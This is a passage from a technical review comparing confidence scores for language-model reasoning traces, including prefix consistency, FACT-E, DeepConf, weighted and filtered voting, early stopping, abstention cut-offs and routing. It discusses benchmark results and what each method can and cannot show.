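where r_C and r_W are the rates at which correct and wrong answers come back. With the rates for GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, the correct answer needs a probability of only about 25%, whereas a plain vote needs more than 50%. Real problems have more possible answers, and the rates differ from problem to problem, so this threshold is only illustrative.

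Each regenerated ending uses about a quarter as many tokens as a full trace if it is as long as the original, so the team gave every method the same budget of generated tokens. They measured how many tokens each method needed to get 99% of the way from the accuracy of a single sample to the level where plain voting stops improving. Across the 20 combinations, the cubed weighting needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting, and 21 times fewer in the best case.

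Those ratios depend heavily on the 99% target, because plain voting improves very slowly near its limit. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, weighted voting reached the 99% target with about a twentieth of the tokens that plain voting needed. At a 75% target, the best weighting needed about 65% as many tokens as plain voting. The method saved little or nothing for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025 and HMMT, where single samples were nearly as accurate as a vote. In those cases, stopping sampling once one answer had a clear lead used fewer tokens.

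Prefix consistency also requires the raw trace and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it, so outside users cannot apply it to the hosted commercial models.

### Comparing a trace with a damaged copy

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell the original reasoning from a deliberately damaged version. The method splits a trace at some step, keeps everything before it, and has the model write a new continuation that omits a step or contains a specified kind of error. The model then chooses between the original continuation and the damaged one.

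In one example, a right triangle has sin D = 0.7 and a side of length 7 opposite angle D. The original continuation divides 7 by 0.7 to get a hypotenuse of 10, then uses Pythagoras' theorem to find the remaining side, √51. The damaged version treats the remaining side as the hypotenuse and answers 10.

FACT-E calculates two scores. Intra-chain faithfulness, F, is the share of these comparisons in which the model prefers the original. For chain-to-answer consistency, C, the model judges several times whether the trace is sufficient to reach the correct answer. C is the average over these judgments, with each "yes" counted as its probability and each "no" as zero. The final score is R = F × C. A trace that wins seven of nine comparisons and has a consistency of 0.9 gets 0.70.

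Sun and colleagues used R to choose among candidate answers from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on two maths benchmarks and CSQA. The full version, which tests every split, was more accurate than self-consistency in eight of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, less accurate in three and equally accurate in one. Its average advantage was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for a version that tests only three random splits per trace, so testing more splits did not improve the selection. The self-consistency baseline may have been weak, because the paper reports a temperature of zero for all models, the same problem as in Mao and Venkat's tests.

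Sun and colleagues interpret the method causally. They argue that a model's judgment of its own reasoning mixes real logical quality with hidden biases, such as a tendency to approve its own work, and that the inserted errors act as an instrumental variable that separates the two. An instrumental variable is an outside influence that affects the outcome only by changing the cause being studied. For example, a school admission lottery changes who attends the school and should affect later earnings only through attendance.

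FACT-E does not clearly meet this condition. Sun and colleagues state that the inserted noise influences both the continuation and the model's evaluation of it. The instrument is valid only if the noise affects the evaluation solely through the quality of the steps. But the noise can also change the final answer, as in the triangle example, where the answer changes from √51 to 10. A model could reject the damaged version because of its answer, without examining the steps, and the patching experiments on VAIR showed how strongly the answer affects a model's verdict. FACT-E also does not compute an instrumental-variable estimate, which would relate the change in the judgment to the size of the change in the cause.

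The design does support a narrower causal claim about how inserting an error affects the model's preference. Both continuations follow the same text and come from the same model, so a bias towards familiar style should largely cancel out. The comparison does not establish that the original is sound. If a trace relies on the false principle about shared primes, the model could still prefer it every time to a copy with an added arithmetic slip, which would give the trace an F of 1.

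FACT-E can still detect weaknesses in a trace with a correct answer. It gave a score of 0.596 to one trace about a power of 1 that cited the irrelevant rule that any number to the power of 0 is 1. But this is only one example, and the main tests measure answer accuracy. Even the tests with deliberately flawed example solutions in the prompt measure how many new questions the model answers correctly, not how many flawed steps are found.

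### Wording and internal confidence

The wording of a trace may affect how much readers trust it, regardless of its confidence score. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisively each step is worded with estimates of the model's internal confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the wording from 0 to 1, with "this is certainly the case" scoring higher than "this might be the case". The internal estimates were DeepConf's token confidence, the Recurrent Confidence Chain and a new score based on resampling.

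To compute the resampling score, the team gives the model the question and all steps before step i, then samples ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, judges whether step i is consistent with each continuation, and the share of "yes" answers is the step's confidence. To limit computation, they score at most 20 steps per trace.

Whole traces are hard to compare step by step because two traces for one question may divide the work differently, so the fifth step of one has no counterpart in the other. Starting every continuation from the same point avoids this problem, but the step boundaries are still arbitrary. Gani and colleagues split traces at blank lines, which can separate a calculation from its result or make "Wait, let me check" a step of its own. A 200-token continuation may also cover several steps or stop before it reaches the content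 of the original step.

The table gives average scores for QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Recurrent Confidence Chain | DeepConf | Step resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 86.9% | 0.753 | 0.885 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 11.2% | 0.545 | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.700 |
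| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 62.8% | 0.834 | 0.763 | 0.909 | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 6.3% | 0.680 | 0.714 | 0.726 | 0.653 |

QwQ-32B's accuracy was about 76 points lower on HLE than on AIME, but its resampling score was only 0.09 lower. Its wording was noticeably more hesitant on HLE, by 0.21, but this difference was still small given that the model was mostly right on AIME and mostly wrong on HLE.

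The HLE rows also show that the internal estimates score wrong answers differently. Only 11.2% of QwQ-32B's answers were right, so the right answers have little effect on the average scores. Whatever scores the right answers had, the wrong answers must average at least 0.80 on the Recurrent Confidence Chain and at most 0.68 on DeepConf. Some of this gap comes from the choice of scale, because DeepConf has no natural upper limit and the team divided its scores by 8 and capped them at 1.

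Rankings, which do not depend on that choice, also differ. Across traces, decisiveness had a Spearman correlation of 0.631 with DeepConf but only 0.104 with step resampling. A large share of wrong AIME answers ranked among the most confident errors under DeepConf, while under step resampling the share was especially high on LegalBench, a set of legal questions. Whether a model counts as "internally confident" in a wrong answer therefore depends on which estimate the researcher chose.

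The models' wording more often understated than overstated their internal confidence, at least according to the token-based estimates. The Recurrent Confidence Chain was higher than decisiveness in 65.4% of cases and lower in 26.9%. Training on reasoning traces seems to widen this gap. Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1 wrote more hesitantly on SuperGPQA than the ordinary instruction-following version, with decisiveness of 0.463 compared with 0.804, but both token-based estimates were slightly higher. Prompts asking models to express their confidence faithfully made almost no difference to how well their wording matched their internal confidence.

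### Stable errors and unstable valid steps

A step can be stable under resampling and still be wrong. In one MuSR story, Emily moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit, and the question is where Charles would look for it. The reference answer is the passenger cabin, where the logbook belongs. QwQ-32B wrote three steps, tracked the logbook's move to the cockpit and answered wrongly, with a resampling confidence of 1.000. The DeepSeek model wrote 147 steps and answered correctly, with a confidence of 0.535. Prefix consistency has the same problem, since 61.7% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers on AIME recurred after regeneration.

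Valid steps can also be unstable. On the problem about 1071 and 462, a model might begin with repeated division half the time and with prime factors the other half. Both methods work, but each opening step could get a resampling score of only about 0.5. Random sampling, an early cut-off or a mistake by the judge can lower the score further, even when the original step is correct.

These methods also do not reliably detect a false principle that leads to the right answer. If a trace for 1071 and 462 adopts the rule about shared primes early, its regenerated endings will probably also reach 21, giving it a prefix consistency of 1. Its confidence may also rise gradually as it finds the factors 3 and 7, in which case the test for premature confidence would not flag it. A direct test would have people grade the steps of several traces that reach the same correct answer to the same question, then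 check whether valid traces are more stable than invalid ones. The main results of these four studies do not include that comparison.

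## Tests of whether confidence scores improve decisions

A program can use a confidence score to give confident traces more weight in a vote, drop the least confident traces before counting, stop a trace partway through, withhold an answer from the user, or send the question to another model. These decisions depend on more than how well the score ranks traces, so a score can have a high AUROC and change none of them.

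Suppose a model writes five traces for each of two questions. On the easy question, four traces are correct and score 0.92 each, and the wrong one scores 0.90. On the hard question, one trace is correct and scores 0.72, while the other four give the same wrong answer and score 0.70. The AUROC is 0.96 over all ten traces and 1 within each question.

An unweighted vote gets the easy question right and the hard one wrong. Weighting the votes by confidence score still leaves the wrong answer to the hard question ahead, by 2.80 to 0.72, and dropping the lowest-scoring trace leaves it ahead by three votes to one. No score falls below 0.6, so a program that uses that threshold to stop traces, withhold answers or call another model never does any of these.

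The score could help under other settings. Keeping only the highest-scoring trace for each question would correct the answer to the hard question, and a cut-off of 0.8 would flag that question. But a developer has to choose these settings without knowing the answers, and sending a flagged question to another model helps only if that model can solve it.

A real confidence score may also rank questions better than it ranks the traces for one question. Bahuguna measured how far the log-probability of the chosen option exceeded that of the runner-up, using Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA Diamond. Over all questions, this margin was above 10 in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones. The difference between correct and incorrect samples for the same question averaged −1.4 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. Voting means choosing between answers to one question, so this margin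 is unlikely to improve it.

### DeepConf's votes and filters

In August 2025, Fu and colleagues tested whether the DeepConf scores improve voting. For each problem they generated a pool of 4,096 complete traces, drew 512 of them for a vote, and repeated the draw 64 times. The weighted vote for answer a adds up the scores C_t of the traces t that give it:

$$V(a) = \sum_{t} C_t\,\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{answer}(t)=a]$$

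Before the vote, a filter can keep only the top 10% or 90% of traces by score. Keeping 10% leaves about 51 traces. The team tested five open-weight reasoning models on four mathematics competitions, and three of those models on GPQA Diamond too, for a total of 23 combinations of model and benchmark.

Weighting votes by confidence without filtering out any traces had almost no effect. Plain voting averaged 83.0% accuracy, and weighted voting averaged between 83.0% and 83.2%, depending on the confidence score. Keeping only the top 10% of traces by tail confidence, the mean token confidence near the end of a trace, raised the average to 84.5%. The table shows some of the largest gains and losses.

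| Model and benchmark | Plain vote | Top 90% by tail confidence | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
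| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 75.7% |

The 10% filter beat plain voting in 16 of the 23 combinations, tied in one and lost in six. Most of the average gain came from DeepSeek-8B, which improved by an average of 5.5 points across its five benchmarks. The other four models improved by an average of about 0.4 points.

Each competition has 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% and the four-point fall on HMMT each amount to about one problem. Repeating the draw 64 times does not reduce the uncertainty from having so few problems, because every draw uses the same ones.

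Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the most confident traces share a wrong answer. The size of a loss also depends on the confidence score used. For GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, keeping the top 10% of traces gave 80.3% accuracy with average trace confidence and 92.0% with lowest group confidence. A developer would need labelled problems to know which score to use. Fu and colleagues also did not test a filter that keeps the shortest traces, so the gains may not require token probabilities.

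A filter that raises accuracy may still select worse reasoning. Pathak and colleagues tested nine models, and choosing the most confident trace did this for five of them.

### Weighted votes with eight samples

Althoubi tested vote weighting more widely, with eight samples per problem. The seven weights were the score from Althoubi's classifier and the six signals the classifier uses, such as trace length. Testing each weight with eight models on five benchmarks gave 280 combinations. None was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for multiple tests. Before correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

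The p-values are not very informative, because the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of 65,576 problem-method pairs. In the other 1,010 pairs, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in all the rest, weighting improved overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. These weights therefore hardly matter, but the signals may still contain information.

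Most of the ties occur because scores that differ by a few percent cannot overturn a vote of five to three or seven to one. In the first case, the three traces would need an average weight more than 1.67 times that of the five. In the second, the single trace would need more than seven times the average weight of the others.

More samples do not solve the problem, because an answer's total weight is still its number of votes times their average weight. Althoubi's result is therefore consistent with DeepConf's, and weighting alone had almost no effect with either eight samples or 512.

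### Filters in smaller pools

A filter can overturn a large lead because it removes votes entirely. Althoubi notes that the 280 combinations do not include filtering, so their results do not contradict DeepConf's gains.

Filtering leaves fewer traces to vote, which can make the vote less accurate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, and its confidence score doesn't help distinguish correct traces from incorrect ones on this question. A plain vote among 128 or 512 traces is almost always right. A vote among 51 traces kept from 512 is right about 93% of the time, and a vote among 13 kept from 128 about 77%. A single trace kept from eight is right only 60% of the time. Filtering is worthwhile only if it gains more accuracy on other questions than it loses on questions like this one.

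Attempts to reproduce DeepConf in 2026 had mixed results. Liu and colleagues used 128 traces per question and found that DeepConf's scores changed the majority vote only marginally, though the 10% filter performed poorly. They attribute the filter's poor performance to the smaller pool of traces and do not count it as evidence against filtering.

*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a method that weights votes by how confidence changes during a trace. On average, the method beat majority voting by 5.4%, DeepConf's average-confidence score by 4.8% and DeepConf's 10% tail filter by 1.7%. These margins imply that the tail filter beat majority voting by about 3.7%, and the average-confidence score beat it by only about 0.6%.

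Gains from using confidence were small in tests with few samples. On WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% for the best DeepConf variant with ten samples and 43.2% for majority voting. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) used eight samples from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and no reasoning training. DeepConf reached 33.4% on GSM8K, while self-consistency scored 31.6% at a temperature of 1 and 41.3% at 0.6, so changing the temperature mattered far more than using confidence.

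Correlated errors can also remove the benefit. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) compares four pools of 160 votes, with a different training method for the models behind each pool, and filters the votes by mean log-probability. Filtering added 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points in three pools but nothing in the pool with the most correlated errors.

A filter can improve a vote only on problems where the vote is wrong but at least one trace is correct. In Mallappa's data, a vote among 16 traces solved 92.0% of the MATH-500 problems, and at least one trace was correct on 92.5%, so no method of choosing among these traces could have gained more than half a percentage point. On GSM8K the possible gain was seven points, but no confidence score consistently improved the vote. The full vote solved 91.0% of the problems, while filtered votes solved between 87.7% and 93.3%, depending on the score and the share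 of traces kept.

DeepSeek-8B had much more room to improve on HMMT, where plain voting failed on about 30% of the problems and the filter corrected nearly half of those failures. Mallappa's model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so differences between the models may also explain part of the contrast. A fair test would vary the number of traces for one model on one set of problems and include a filter based on length.

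### Stopping early

DeepConf also has a version that saves tokens by stopping traces before they finish. Tail confidence is not available until a trace ends, so this version uses lowest group confidence, the smallest average over any window of 2,048 tokens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate 16 complete traces for the problem and score them.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% of these traces pass (the strict setting) or the top 90% (the lenient one).
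3. Generate more traces, and stop any trace whose current window falls below the threshold. A stopped trace gets no vote.
4. End the sampling when one answer has at least 95% of the weighted vote, or when the number of traces reaches 512.

Fu and colleagues found that the strict setting used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain vote among 512 complete traces. The largest saving, 84.7%, was for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, where accuracy was 97.9%, against 97.1% for the plain vote. The 99.9% result on the same problems came from filtering finished traces, which saves no tokens. For DeepSeek-8B on HMMT, the strict setting used 64% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 69.8% to 77.6%. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, it used 53% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 78.1%. The lenient setting used 17% to 59% fewer tokens and usually left accuracy about the same.

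Much of this saving comes from step 4, which stops sampling once the votes agree. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, 512 complete traces took about 200 million tokens. Stopping low-confidence traces reduced this to 140 million with the strict setting and 194 million with the lenient one. Adding the 95% rule from step 4 reduced these totals to 66 million and 88 million.

The study does not compare DeepConf with a plain vote that follows the same 95% rule. Ding's results suggest that such a rule saves many samples on its own. In a simulation on the gpt-4.1 data, stopping at consensus used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate.

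Mallappa compared early stopping with a simpler way to save tokens, sampling fewer traces. The simulation ran four traces to the end to set a baseline, then applied several stopping rules to the other 12. On MATH-500, with half the tokens of 16 full traces, sampling fewer traces reached 90.0% accuracy and the best stopping rule reached 88.4%. With 70% of the tokens, sampling fewer traces reached 90.8%, compared with 88.7% for a rule based on DeepConf's 2,048-token window. On GSM8K, these methods were within 0.6 points of each other when they used between 40% and 70% of the tokens. Cutting every trace at a fixed length was much less accurate on both benchmarks, because it removed long traces that would have given correct answers.

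Early stopping shows no advantage here, but the gap at half the compute is only about three of the 200 MATH-500 problems, too small to show a clear disadvantage. DeepConf's savings came from much larger budgets, where the complete warm-up traces take up a smaller share of the compute.

Stopping traces very early is even harder, at least when confidence is measured from token probabilities. In Fu and colleagues' tests, keeping only the 10% of traces with the highest confidence, measured over their first tenth, lowered average accuracy from 83.0% to 81.9%. Internal activations may be useful earlier. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) selects one of 64 traces from its activations after 32 tokens and completes only that trace. The method's accuracy is competitive with majority voting.

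Agreement among unfinished traces can also be misleading. *MARS* (2026) describes cases in which most traces favour a wrong answer at an early checkpoint, so a program that stops at consensus returns that answer before the traces can correct it. The paper's method instead predicts whether each trace will change its answer, based partly on how often it has already done so, and stops only when the lead is large enough to remain after the likely changes.

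### Withholding an answer

To withhold unreliable answers, a developer needs a confidence cut-off that keeps the error rate among the remaining answers acceptably low. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a procedure for choosing this cut-off with any confidence score. For each possible cut-off, it calculates the error rate among the accepted answers in a set of labelled examples, then adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound. It chooses the cut-off that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound within the target error rate.

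For example, suppose the target is an error rate of 10%. A cut-off that accepts 200 answers, 12 of them wrong, has an observed error rate of 6% and a standard 95% upper bound of about 9.6%, so it passes. A cut-off that accepts 50 answers, three of them wrong, has the same observed rate but fails because its upper bound is about 14.8%. A poor confidence score can also meet the target, but only by withholding more answers.

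Researchers have also trained models to decide when to decline to answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of this training mostly reflects better answers, not better decisions about when to abstain. For example, a model with 80% accuracy that withheld half its answers at random would have a 20% error rate on the rest. A model with 60% accuracy and a useful confidence score might have a 25% error rate on the half it answered. The first model would look better at abstaining even though it chose at random, so a fair comparison has to hold the answers fixed.

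The ranking of confidence scores can also depend on whether they are compared by correlation or by risk-coverage curve. In Ding's test of gpt-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions, agreement correlated better with correctness than P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true (0.31 compared with 0.19). But agreement did worse on area under the risk-coverage curve (0.44 compared with 0.41, where lower is better). Both differences are well within the noise for 50 questions.

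*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on questions about images and documents, some of which had no answer. On one set of questions, prompting the model to reason step by step and abstain where necessary worked better than applying a cut-off to its stated confidence. With this prompt, the model answered 64.3% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 62.8% of the unanswerable ones. Recognizing unanswerable questions is a different task from predicting errors, since a model may notice that a question lacks information and still not know when its answer to an ordinary question is wrong.

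### Gates and routing

A gate uses a few samples to decide whether a question needs more. Bahuguna's agreement gate drew eight samples and returned the most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed. Otherwise, it took a vote among 64 samples. On GPQA Diamond, the gate scored 36.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 31.2% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 36.9% and 31.3% for always voting among 64. None of the 22 settings tested did meaningfully better than always voting.

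There was room for improvement, since using the reference answers to choose the best number of samples for each question would have given 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same samples were used for both choosing and scoring. The gate did reduce the average number of samples to 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama, but Bahuguna did not compare it with a fixed vote of the same size, so even this reduction may be no better than taking fewer samples for every question.

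Another gate, based on average token entropy, also failed to improve on the better of one sample and 64 votes, probably because the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was. The solutions averaged about 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, and removing that token changed mean entropy only from 0.2232 to 0.2237. Entropy at the answer token itself averaged 0.0536.

Routing sends questions with low agreement to a larger model. Ding simulated this with the three gpt-4.1 models, using the majority answer from each.

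| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the smallest model (nano) | 0.30 |
| Always the middle model (mini) | 0.40 |
| Always the largest model (gpt-4.1) | 0.33 |
| Random routing, best setting | 0.34 |
| Routing by agreement, best setting | 0.36 |
| Perfect routing | 0.44 |

Ding labels these figures as GPQA results, but they are close to each model's average over GPQA and AIME. Agreement was a slightly better guide than chance, but routing by agreement did worse than using the middle model for every question. Routing sent the low-agreement questions to the largest model, which was less accurate on these tests than the middle one. Routing could work better with a larger model that is clearly stronger on hard questions, but here even perfect routing would have gained only four points over always using mini.
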